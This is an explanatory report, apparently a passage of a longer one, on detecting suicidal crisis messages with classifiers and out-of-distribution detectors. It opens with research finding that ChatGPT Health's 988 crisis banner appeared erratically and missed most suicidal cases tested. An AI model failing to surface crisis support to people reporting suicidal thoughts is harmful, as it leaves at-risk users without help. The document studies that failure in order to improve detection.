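A crisis message can also contain a lot of text unrelated to the crisis. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it carried out between 9 and 11 January. The researchers mainly studied triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient should seek care, but they also recorded whether a banner appeared with a link to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. According to Advisory Board (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that ChatGPT Health is supposed to refer users to 988 when they express suicidal intent.

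The researchers wrote each case in two versions. One contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They sent each version 16 times in separate conversations, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether something such as cost made it hard to get care.

In one case, a 27-year-old man had had suicidal thoughts for weeks, had a method in mind and wanted help. The banner appeared in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 that included normal results. ChatGPT Health gave the same triage advice in all 32 conversations, telling him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one reply to the version with results, it explained that they did not suggest a medical cause for the thoughts.

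The laboratory results look like what Arora and colleagues call background features, since normal results do not make a man with suicidal thoughts any safer. But the longer version also added vital signs, examination findings and a sentence about the results having just arrived, so we cannot tell from the experiment which addition made the difference.

After a reviewer pointed out that this finding was based on a single case, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested five more, bringing the total to seven cases and 224 conversations. They list the results in their supplement. Each number below is out of 16.

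| Case | Banner with test results | Banner without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts for weeks, method in mind | 0 | 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 | 7 |
| Passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression | 2 | 0 |
| Suicidal thoughts in a sleep-deprived new parent | 0 | 0 |
| First-ever suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | 0 | 0 |
| Suicidal thoughts after losing a job | 0 | 0 |
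| Suicidal thoughts while drinking | 0 | 0 |

Test results had no consistent effect on the banner. They removed it in all 16 conversations in the first case, but made it more common in the second case and slightly more common in the third. In their published response to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the banner as unpredictably inconsistent and reject the idea of a simple suppression mechanism.

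The researchers also report that the banner appeared less reliably when the patient described a method. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the hospital system where many of them work, quotes the senior author calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence for this claim is weak. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 conversations (17%) that mentioned a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) that did not, and 23 of those 25 came from the antidepressant case.

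The paper and its supplement also differ on which cases involved a method. The paper counts the person who was drinking, while the supplement counts the new parent instead. This does not change the totals, because the banner never appeared in either case. But with so few cases, each containing 16 near-copies of the same message, one different case could reverse the comparison.

The most serious result, which does not depend on that comparison, is that the banner never appeared in 10 of the 14 versions, even though the patient reported suicidal thoughts in each. Those versions covered 160 conversations. The person who had lost a job wrote explicitly of thoughts about killing themselves, so the failure was not limited to hints or to messages padded with test results.

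OpenAI has not publicly explained why the banner behaved this way. A separate classifier may decide when to show it, and a long list of normal results could lower that classifier's score. The classifier may also have learned from ordinary chat and handle medical forms badly. Or the product may use rules that have little to do with the message's wording. The results do not show which explanation is right, and none of them easily accounts for the antidepressant case, where adding results helped.

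The researchers counted only the banner, not any advice about crisis support that the chatbot gave in its reply. They also tested the product in its first week, and OpenAI may have changed it since.

### The reply about the test format

The triage results drew more attention than the banner. ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 conversations that doctors judged to be emergencies. These conversations covered just two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors involved a severe asthma attack. In March 2026, a group of Australian researchers replied that the format of the test might be responsible for the errors.

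Unlike a typical patient's message, the test message arranged the information under headings and included instructions to rely only on that information and choose one of four letters, even if the chatbot would otherwise have asked a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) first tested five other models on 17 cases of their own. The models were right 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time when the messages sounded like a patient's.

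In the asthma case, the answer format greatly affected some models' recommendations. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

The researchers have since revised the paper and added a larger experiment that weakens the original argument. They ran all 60 of the original study's cases through six models. This time, accuracy was slightly higher with the exact exam prompt (81.8%) than with natural messages and free answers (78.7%). Accuracy was highest (84.4%) when the models received a natural message and then had to choose a letter.

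In the four emergency versions, the models' advice counted as not urgent enough 17% of the time with the exam prompt and 50% of the time with natural messages and free answers. But all the free answers in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the scorers had to place in the 24-to-48-hour category because it fell short of sending the patient to an emergency department. The measured error rate depends on the format and the scoring. The revised paper does not support the claim that natural conversation would have corrected the errors.

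Fraile Navarro and colleagues scored triage advice from other models. They did not test the banner, and they could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in their region. Their results therefore neither confirm nor refute the finding that the banner disappeared.

The criticism of the format applies indirectly to the banner test, which used the same kind of message. People in crisis rarely describe themselves under headings and ask for a letter grade, and the banner may work better on ordinary messages. But the format alone cannot explain why the banner did not appear for one version of the 27-year-old's message, because both versions used the exam format and the banner appeared every time for the other. To find out whether the same thing happens to real users, researchers would have to send ChatGPT Health naturally worded messages with and without test results.

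## How out-of-distribution detection works

Most of the classifiers described so far score every message they receive, no matter how little it resembles their training data. An out-of-distribution detector adds a second score, *s*(*x*), for how familiar a message looks, and compares it with a threshold γ. If *s*(*x*) is below γ, the system abstains, meaning it makes no automatic decision and passes the message on.

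Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that a working system has to make a yes-or-no decision. The threshold, γ, therefore matters as much as the score. Developers rarely have examples of the unfamiliar messages they want to catch, so they usually set γ using familiar messages alone, often at a value that lets 95% of them pass.

Under that convention, a helpline's system would abstain on 50,000 of every million familiar messages, while a crisis filter with a specificity of 0.992 would raise about 8,000 false alarms. Reading those 50,000 messages at a minute each would take more than 800 hours. If crises were no more common among them than elsewhere, at 0.15%, the readers would find 75 crises. The service could instead let 99.5% of familiar messages pass, which would cut the reading to 5,000 messages but also let more unfamiliar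 messages through.

### What happens after the system abstains

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues suggest that a system could withhold its prediction, ask a person or gather more information. On a crisis line, withholding a prediction is safe only if the message is then handled in some other way.

A human reviewer can check the earlier conversation and recognise danger that no program has learned to detect. But reading takes time, and the reviewer may not know why the program flagged a message as unusual. DEEPLENS, a tool by Song and colleagues, groups out-of-distribution texts by topic and highlights their important words. In a test with 24 programmers, participants found an average of 3.54 types of out-of-distribution text with the full tool and 1.25 without the grouping and highlighting. They were investigating datasets, so the test did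 not measure how quickly a counsellor could judge danger in a single message.

Checking unfamiliar messages with a second, larger model takes less staff time. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for customer service. DistilBERT first assigns each request to a category. If the request looks unfamiliar, a version of Meta's Llama model picks one of DistilBERT's three best guesses or rejects all three.

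With Llama fine-tuned for the task, the system's F1 on real requests was 0.852 when it sent few requests to Llama, 0.857 when it sent a moderate number and 0.850 when it sent all of them. Sending everything to the larger model therefore gained nothing. Without fine-tuning, F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.748 as Llama received more requests, so consulting a second model can also make decisions worse. Even the fine-tuned model was wrong about half the time when it classified a request as fitting no category, an error that may only annoy someone in customer service.

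The system could also ask the writer a question. If someone asks a friend to take their dog starting Friday, asking "Are you going away?" might clarify what no classifier could work out from the text. An automatic question takes almost no staff time, but it delays help for a person in danger, who may answer falsely or not at all. It would also seem odd to many people who are fine. A service with few staff could use a second model or a question for most abstentions, but it would still need someone to read the messages that remained unclear.

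### Scores from the classifier's output

The simplest detectors use numbers that the classifier already calculates. A neural network gives each category *k* a raw score, called a logit and written *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and the detector treats a low value as a sign that a message is unlike the training data. Suppose a message has logits of 3 for "no crisis" and −2 for "crisis". Its maximum probability is 20.09 / (20.09 + 0.14), or 0.993, so the detector doesn't flag it. A message with logits of 0 and 0.2 has a maximum probability of 0.55, and the detector flags it. But the flagged message may just be ambiguous, such as a joke about dying in a game, and the training data may have contained hundreds like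 it.

With only two categories, the maximum probability and the crisis score both depend only on the difference between the logits, so the maximum probability adds no information. Suppose a service flags messages with a crisis probability above 0.048, the threshold implied by the preferences of Cerebral's staff. It would flag the ambiguous message, which scores 0.55. If the system also abstains when the maximum probability is below 0.9, it abstains on messages with crisis probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, which are all flagged anyway. Abstention would send extra messages to reviewers only if its cut-off were above 0.952, and the service could get the same result by lowering its crisis threshold.

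The energy score also uses the logits but takes their size into account. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) explains that it skips the step of making the probabilities add up to 1. Its formula is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ),

and a higher energy suggests a more foreign input. The table adds two messages to the example.

| Logit for "no crisis" | Logit for "crisis" | Maximum probability | Energy |
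|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.993 | −3.01 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.80 |
| 0 | −5 | 0.993 | −0.01 |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.55 | −6.60 |

The first and third messages have the same maximum probability, but the third has a much higher energy because neither category received a high logit. The fourth has high logits for both categories, as might happen if a message contained strong signs of each. Its energy is low, so an energy detector treats it as familiar even though the classifier gives the two categories similar probabilities.

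### Distance and perplexity

Before it calculates logits, a network represents a message as a long list of numbers, its features *h*(*x*). The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these are from the average features of each training category. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the squared distance to the nearest category is

*d*²(*x*) = min over *c* of (*h*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_c).

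Here μ_c is the average for category *c*, and Σ is a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a departure from the average count for more on a feature that usually varies little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A message that is 5 units from the average on only the first feature has a squared distance of 25, while one that is 5 units away on only the second has a squared distance of 0.25.

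*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) describes two alternatives. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data, so features that vary within every category count for less. A nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the few most similar training examples, so it doesn't assume that each category forms a single cluster around its average.

Perplexity requires no classifier. A language model trained on familiar text estimates the probability of each word given the words before it. For a message of *T* words,

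perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)).

If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Averaging over the words keeps long messages from seeming unusual just because of their length, but it also reduces the effect of a single strange word. If one word in a five-word message, such as the Scots "thole", has a probability of 1 in 200,000, the perplexity rises from 20 to 126. In a fifty-word message, the same word raises it only to 24.

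The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related method that scores a text by the ratio between the probabilities that a pretrained language model and its fine-tuned version give it. A strange word then affects the score less if both models give it a low probability.

### Training on sample outliers

All the scores so far can be calculated without any foreign examples. Outlier exposure uses some in training. Developers collect texts that belong to none of the categories and add a second term to the usual loss:

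average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over familiar texts + λ × average of *H*(*f*(*x*′), *U*) over outliers.

*U* gives every category the same probability, and *H*, the cross-entropy, grows as the model's prediction moves away from that. With two categories, the penalty is about 2.5 for an outlier given probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and 0.69, the minimum, for one given 0.5 and 0.5. Training therefore moves the model's predictions for outliers toward equal probabilities, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to classifying familiar texts correctly. Developers can also add a category for outliers.

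Researchers disagree about how far this training carries over to other outliers. Diers and Pigorsch trained a detector with pictures of food as outliers and found that it also recognised other kinds of foreign picture. But Li and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It later identified bottles and cans as foreign but not mice or hamsters, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

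Li and colleagues also found that outlier exposure lowered an image model's accuracy by more than 10% on altered pictures of familiar categories. An atypical crisis message also belongs to a familiar category, so a classifier trained to be unsure about unusual text might become worse at recognising such messages. The service would then depend on reviewers to catch them.

### The first systematic comparison for text

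In 2021, Arora and colleagues tested whether the best score depends on the kind of shift. They took maximum softmax probability from a RoBERTa classifier and perplexity from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model of about the same size. They fine-tuned both models on the same familiar text and compared the two scores on 14 pairs of familiar and foreign datasets. The foreign texts differed in source or genre in 12 pairs and belonged to new categories in the other two. They also tested eight pairs with "challenge" data, which researchers had designed to expose weaknesses in language models.

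The table shows how well each score separated foreign from familiar texts in a selection of pairs, measured by AUROC.

| Familiar text | Foreign text | Perplexity | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | 0.680 | 0.765 |
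| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Wikipedia texts in four categories | Wikipedia texts in other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, edited to reverse the verdict | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with a spelling mistake | 0.439 | 0.577 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with a phrase repeated five times | 0.196 | 0.516 |

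Perplexity was better in 11 of the 12 pairs where the source or genre changed, all except MNLI and RTE. Softmax confidence was better in both pairs with new categories. The reason is that a classifier learns to ignore features that don't help it choose a label, whereas a language model has to predict every word, including those that reveal only the genre. Arora and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where they knew the exact probabilities. Softmax confidence did not detect changes in the background features, however large they were.

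The high AUROCs for perplexity are less impressive given the classifier's accuracy. RoBERTa trained on SST-2 classified 93.8% of familiar reviews correctly and 94.4% of the Yelp reviews, so a system that abstained on unfamiliar text would have withheld thousands of correct decisions. In another pair of datasets, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, so abstaining would have been sensible, but the AUROC for perplexity was slightly lower, at 0.946. A helpline cannot tell from high perplexity alone whether its classifier is likely to be wrong. Arora and colleagues suggest that developers who mainly face a change of genre may do better to adapt the classifier than to detect the change.

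Both methods did badly on most of the challenge data. Some of these sentence pairs contained cues that had predicted a label in training but no longer did, so the classifier was confident and wrong. Small changes, such as one misspelt word, barely affected either score. Repetition reversed the perplexity ranking because repeated phrases are easy for a language model to predict. The lowest AUROC, 0.045, came from pairs in which the second sentence copied most of the first but replaced a word with its opposite. Perplexity succeeded on one challenge set, with an AUROC of 0.983, probably because the sentences in that set all followed a few templates.

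Li and colleagues later repeated one of these comparisons with BART, another pretrained model. At a threshold that let 95% of familiar sentence pairs pass, more than 95% of the unfamiliar pairs from one dataset and more than 92% from another also passed. A detector that guessed at random would have let 95% of the unfamiliar pairs pass.

### What has improved since

The strongest recent methods use much more of the information in a text. A common approach averages the features of all its tokens before measuring the distance. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small example how averaging can make a foreign text look familiar. Suppose familiar texts have one token near the point (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have tokens near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No token in a foreign text is near a familiar one, but both kinds of text average to (0, 0).

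Their method learns which tokens to give the most weight instead of weighting them all equally. They tested it on a model that summarises BBC news, with the threshold set to let 95% of familiar articles pass. The share of unfamiliar texts that passed, averaged over four sources, fell from 27.8% with the best earlier method to 4.7% with theirs. The share was zero for Reddit posts. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are much closer to BBC news, it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%.

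The same method helped much less on translation, where the share of foreign texts that passed fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%. For one set of news sentences, 94% passed. Hofmann and colleagues caution that good results on particular datasets may not reflect a detector's general ability, because most of the foreign texts it could receive remain untested.

Outlier exposure has become more practical because language models can now write the outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama to write them, then trained classifiers with an extra category for out-of-distribution text.

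| Task and foreign text | Softmax | Energy | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments; a different toxicity dataset | 0.658 | 0.687 | 0.966 | 0.987 |
| Harmful chatbot replies; other kinds of harm | 0.536 | 0.590 | 0.744 | 0.864 |

These are large gains, but the researchers trained a separate classifier for each foreign dataset, so they knew roughly what to ask Llama for. Detection in the second row was far from perfect even with real outliers of the right kind. The extra category also lowered accuracy on the original tasks, from 92.0% to 89.3% in the first row and from 83.5% to 79.8% in the second.

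Much of the progress has come from better text features. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compared many combinations of language models and detectors and found that feature quality mattered most. With features from large language models, elaborate neural detectors did no better than simple ones such as nearest neighbours. *NLP-ADBench* (2024), which tested 19 methods on eight datasets, also found that good pretrained features combined with a separate detector beat systems that learn features and detection together. A small service could therefore try nearest neighbours first.

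*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns only from about 40,000 harmless chatbot requests and flags whatever differs from them. One version had AUROCs between 0.963 and 0.994 on six collections of toxic or hateful text, far higher than those of older detection scores applied to modern features. On XSTest, a set of chatbot prompts, its AUROC was only 0.580.

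The high results are probably due partly to genre. The harmless examples were instructions to a chatbot, while much of the harmful text came from social media, so the detector could succeed partly by distinguishing posts from instructions. Two of its four measures also compare each message with the others in the test set, which was full of hateful posts and so very different from a helpline's traffic. Even at its best result, most of the detector's flags would be false alarms if crises were rare. It caught 95% of one collection's offensive posts while flagging 2% of harmless requests. At the same rates, if 0.15% of messages were crises, about 7% of the flagged messages would be crises.

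Differences in message length can inflate results in a similar way. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested a detector that separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919. The AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. Another detector's AUROC fell only from 0.890 to 0.828, so some detectors depend on length less than others. Crisis messages may also differ in length from routine ones, so a helpline should test a detector on messages of similar length.

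No single score has worked best for every kind of shift. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for a likelihood score, closely related to perplexity, when the programming language changed. When only the words in the code changed, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.663 in classification tasks and softmax confidence reached 0.571.

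A score can even rank messages backwards. Saghir scored hateful tweets by their distance from ordinary tweets and got an AUROC of 0.444, which means the hateful tweets more often scored as the familiar ones. Their average was farther from the centre of the ordinary tweets, but they were clustered so tightly that many were closer to that centre than ordinary tweets were. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644.

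## Why a detector can pass over an unusual crisis message

Saghir's detector scored hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues argue that we should expect such failures because most detectors don't measure what their users want to know.

### The wrong-question argument

Training a classifier favours features that separate the known categories and does not push the network to learn others. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog as a truck because the dog shares the features the network uses to recognise trucks. The task itself is not especially hard, since any person could tell a dog from a truck.

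A detector built on this classifier can use only what the classifier has learned. Uncertainty scores, such as the maximum softmax probability, measure how unsure the model is about which known label applies. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's learned features are from those of the training examples. Neither measures the probability that the input came from another distribution.

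A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar input because two labels fit it, and it can confidently label an unfamiliar one. An unfamiliar input's features can also lie among those of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues conclude that some errors would remain no matter how developers designed the detection score.

To test this, they trained a small image network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' because the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

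Larger models made similar errors. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on three collections of unfamiliar pictures and set the softmax threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures would pass. On average, 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures also passed.

Sometimes a network has learned useful features, but the detector can't tell which ones they are. When researchers kept only the combinations of features that best separated a particular foreign collection from familiar data, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best choice for one collection made detection worse on others, so developers would need to know in advance what kind of foreign inputs to expect.

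Some poor results have a simpler cause, an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one of the model's training categories was mistakenly labeled as foreign. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A gap still remained between ordinary detectors and one with access to foreign examples, which supports Li and colleagues' main point.

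### Larger models, ensembles and other remedies

Detection improved with larger models. With one of the smallest networks, 83% of the pictures in the hardest foreign collection passed the softmax test, compared with 56% for a very large model pretrained on internet pictures. But even a classifier trained on the large model's features to separate familiar from foreign pictures had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and the ordinary detectors scored lower.

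An ensemble uses several models and treats differences between their predictions as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. The predictions differ most where training data are scarce. With enough familiar data, they become similar and the warning weakens, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. Li and colleagues tested a related method that estimates how uncertain a model's parameters are. As they added familiar training data, the method became worse at detecting pictures unlike those in the training data, until it was little better than a single model.

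Outlier exposure improved detection of most new kinds of picture, though it reduced accuracy, as described earlier. It did not help with handwritten digits, which looked very different from the sample outliers.

Generative models avoid the first premise because they learn the distribution of the inputs themselves, without labels. But a low probability under the familiar distribution does not mean that an input probably came from another one. That depends on a ratio:

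*p*(foreign | *x*) increases with *p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x* | familiar).

In a simple example from the paper, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The value −3 is about 3,000 times more probable under the familiar curve than under the foreign one, while 2 is about 7 times more probable under the foreign curve. A generative model would still score −3 as more foreign than 2, because −3 is about 12 times less probable than 2 under the familiar curve.

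Generative models are also sensitive to irrelevant variety. If the training pictures show 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, and the model learns how common each breed is, it will typically score a dog as 100 times more unusual than a cat. A language model could similarly score routine messages as unusual just because people word them in many ways.

### What carries over to text

Li and colleagues ran only one test on text, the BART experiment described earlier. For one of the two foreign datasets, their table shows that 83% to 88% of the pairs passed, while the paper's main text reports over 92%. The other dataset used the same task as the training data, so BART may have classified many of its pairs correctly, and failing to detect those pairs as foreign would do no harm.

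In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on examples of both familiar and foreign text. In 20 of their 22 comparisons, it separated new examples with an AUROC of at least 0.967, often where perplexity and softmax confidence had failed. The words usually contained enough information to tell the two kinds of text apart, but those two methods had no foreign examples to show which words mattered. One of the two exceptions was a set of film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the verdict, where the AUROC was only 0.775.

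Text classifiers also have an advantage over the small image networks, because pretraining gives them many features the labels don't require, so the first premise is weaker for text. But choosing which features the detector should use is no easier, and fine-tuning may weaken features that don't help with the labels.

The dog test is also an imperfect parallel because a dog belongs to none of the network's categories, while an unusual crisis message belongs to one the classifier already has. Detection matters only if the classifier has put the message in the wrong category, and an uncertainty score cannot detect an error made with high confidence.

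### Three messages

Suppose a messaging service uses a classifier trained mostly on explicit, correctly spelled crisis messages. The writers of these three invented messages are all suicidal:

- "The library books are back and I've cancelled the papers. Thank you for being so kind this year."
- "i dnot wnat to be alvie anymroe plaese hlep"
- "Orange again tonight, Priya." The writer and a friend have agreed that "orange" means having suicidal thoughts.

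The table shows what each score would probably do. These are predictions from how the scores work, not test results.

| Message | Softmax confidence | Feature distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, everyday words | Passes: confidently "no crisis" | Passes: close to ordinary thank-you notes | Passes: every word is predictable |
| Misspelled but explicit | Flags it only if the classifier is unsure | May flag it, depending on how the network represents the misspellings | Flags it: most of the words are improbable |
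| Private code | Probably passes: no sign of a crisis | Probably passes: resembles other short messages to friends | May flag it: common words in an odd combination |

The calm message is the hardest to detect because, like the earlier note about the dog, someone in no danger could have written it. A detector that flagged it would also have to flag the harmless version.

Perplexity should flag the misspelled message because so many of its words are wrong. If ordinary text has a perplexity of 20 and each misspelled word has a probability of 1 in 20,000, misspelling half the words raises the perplexity to about 630. Misspelling one word in twenty raises it only to 28, which helps explain why perplexity failed in Arora and colleagues' test, where each sentence pair had a single misspelling. The perplexity flag is useful only if the classifier has missed the message. If the classifier still recognizes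 "wnat to be alvie", it will label the message a crisis anyway.

The coded message might have high perplexity, but it might also look like talk about the colour of the sky. Even if the detector flags it, a reviewer who sees only those four words has no reason to suspect danger. The reviewer would need to see the earlier conversation or ask Priya.

### Fifty crises among ten thousand messages

Even a perfect detector of unusual messages would create a lot of work for reviewers. Suppose a service receives a million messages, of which 10,000 are unusual, and 50 of those are crisis messages. The detector sends all 10,000 to reviewers, who find the 50. At a minute per message, they spend about 167 hours reading, or more than three hours for each crisis message.

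That is 199 harmless messages for every genuine crisis. The staff at Cerebral were willing to read 20. To meet that standard, about 4.8% of unusual messages would have to be crises, nearly ten times the share in this example. The detector would also add fewer than 50 crises, because the classifier would already have flagged some of them. If the classifier had flagged 30, the detector would add only 20.

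Real detectors also flag familiar messages by mistake. In one test on toxic comments, Abbas and colleagues' detector removed 60% of the foreign text. If 10,000 of a million messages were unusual, a detector that flagged 60% of them and 5% of the familiar ones would give reviewers 6,000 unusual messages, containing 30 crises, and 49,500 familiar ones. If 0.15% of all messages were crises and the mistakes were random, the flagged familiar messages would contain about 72 crises. Reviewers would then find more crises among the messages flagged by mistake than among those flagged correctly, although the classifier might already have caught most of those 72.

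The service could save time by reading the unusual messages with the highest crisis scores first. That would probably put the misspelled message near the top, but it would leave the calm and coded ones near the bottom.

Staff shortages limit other kinds of moderation too. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) concludes that the number of flagged posts people have time to review matters most. The mix of cases can also affect reviewers' judgement. In *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants who received mostly one kind of case were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer after many cases of the same kind in a row. The researchers do not consider this finding conclusive, but it suggests that a reviewer who had dismissed 200 harmless messages might misjudge the next harmless one as a crisis.

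### Whose messages look unusual

A message can also be unusual because of who wrote it. According to *FairOD* (2020), outlier detectors can flag members of minority groups just because there are fewer of them in the data, even when membership is unrelated to what the detector is meant to find.

Perplexity could easily have this effect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English. For all six language models tested, perplexity was 2.4 to 5.1 times as high on the African American English text. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 67.7 compared with 15.5. Some of the difference may be because an AI model wrote the standard versions, which were probably tidier than the real tweets.

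*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, found higher perplexity on real tweets associated with African American users than on real tweets associated with white users. Larger models had lower perplexity on both, but the gap did not close. *Classist Tools* (2024) similarly found higher perplexity for lower-class speakers in dialogue from shows.

The evidence is mixed on whether second-language writing looks less typical, but mistakes can make it so. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) studied detectors of AI-written text, which tend to treat predictable writing as machine-written. Correcting the grammar of second-language essays raised their detector scores by 0.15 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the mistakes had made the essays less predictable.

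A limited vocabulary can have the opposite effect. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) found that the second-language essays that every detector mistook for AI writing had lower perplexity than the others. A detector that flags high perplexity might therefore catch a second-language writer who makes many mistakes but miss one who uses simple, correct sentences.

None of these studies tested an out-of-distribution detector. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on unequal review. The researchers took English posts labelled as hateful or harmless and generated versions of them in a mixture of Tamil and English and in Tamil alone. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT on the English posts. This classifier allowed posts with low scores, flagged those with high scores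 and sent the rest to a reviewer. The researchers chose both thresholds using English posts. They also tested a simpler rule that sent a post to review whenever the classifier's confidence was low.

| Version of the posts | Sent to review | Sent to review under the confidence rule | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 19.7% | 4.0% | 6.9% |
| Tamil and English | 29.7% | 41.7% | 1.1% | 10.4% |
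| Tamil | 63.7% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 6.0% |

Reviewers received more than four times as many posts in Tamil as in English, although the content was meant to be the same. The posts were machine-generated, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the candidates, so the rates might differ for posts written by people.

The additional review reduced the number of hateful posts that got through. On a crisis line, a human reviewer might likewise understand a Scots message that the classifier would have missed. But if there are too few reviewers, or they do not know the dialect, the people who write in it wait longer and more strangers read their private messages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns of such delays for speakers of languages in which a classifier is less confident.

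Abstaining on a model's least confident predictions can also widen the accuracy gap between groups on the predictions that remain, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues use hypothetical decisions about credit and reoffending to argue that a neutral uncertainty threshold can lead to unlawful discrimination under British law if it sends some groups to slower manual review more often. They prefer showing reviewers the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. A helpline could do the same, so that an unusual message with a high crisis score keeps its place in the queue.

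*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends setting a separate threshold and review budget for each language, and treating a high review rate as a reason to collect more training data. This requires the system to identify the language, which is harder for languages with little data and probably harder still for dialects and mixed languages. Equal review rates would not be enough on a crisis line. If the classifier misses more crisis messages in Scots, sending fewer Scots messages to reviewers to equalize the rates would put Scots speakers at greater risk.

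### Fitting, combining or generalising

Li and colleagues' objections are strongest when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. A developer who expects a particular change can do much better. Arora and colleagues' word-counting classifier, trained on examples of the misspellings, reached an AUROC of 0.984 on the misspelled sentence pairs, where perplexity and softmax confidence had both done badly.

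*An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) reports good results on images and text from adding an "abstain" category and training it on a large, varied set of examples from outside the classifier's usual data. Li and colleagues found that such a category worked only for inputs similar to its training examples. Both results can hold, because a larger and more varied set is more likely to contain something similar to a new input. A helpline could collect misspellings or messages in a known dialect to train this category, but it couldn't collect codes that two friends haven't invented yet.

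Better measures of uncertainty can help detect text from new categories. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on descriptions of symptoms, such as migraine, that belonged to none of their six categories. One method gave an uncertainty of about 2.5 bits out of a possible 2.58, compared with 1.0 to 2.1 bits for ordinary logits. An unusual crisis message, however, belongs to an existing category and may look like an ordinary non-crisis message.

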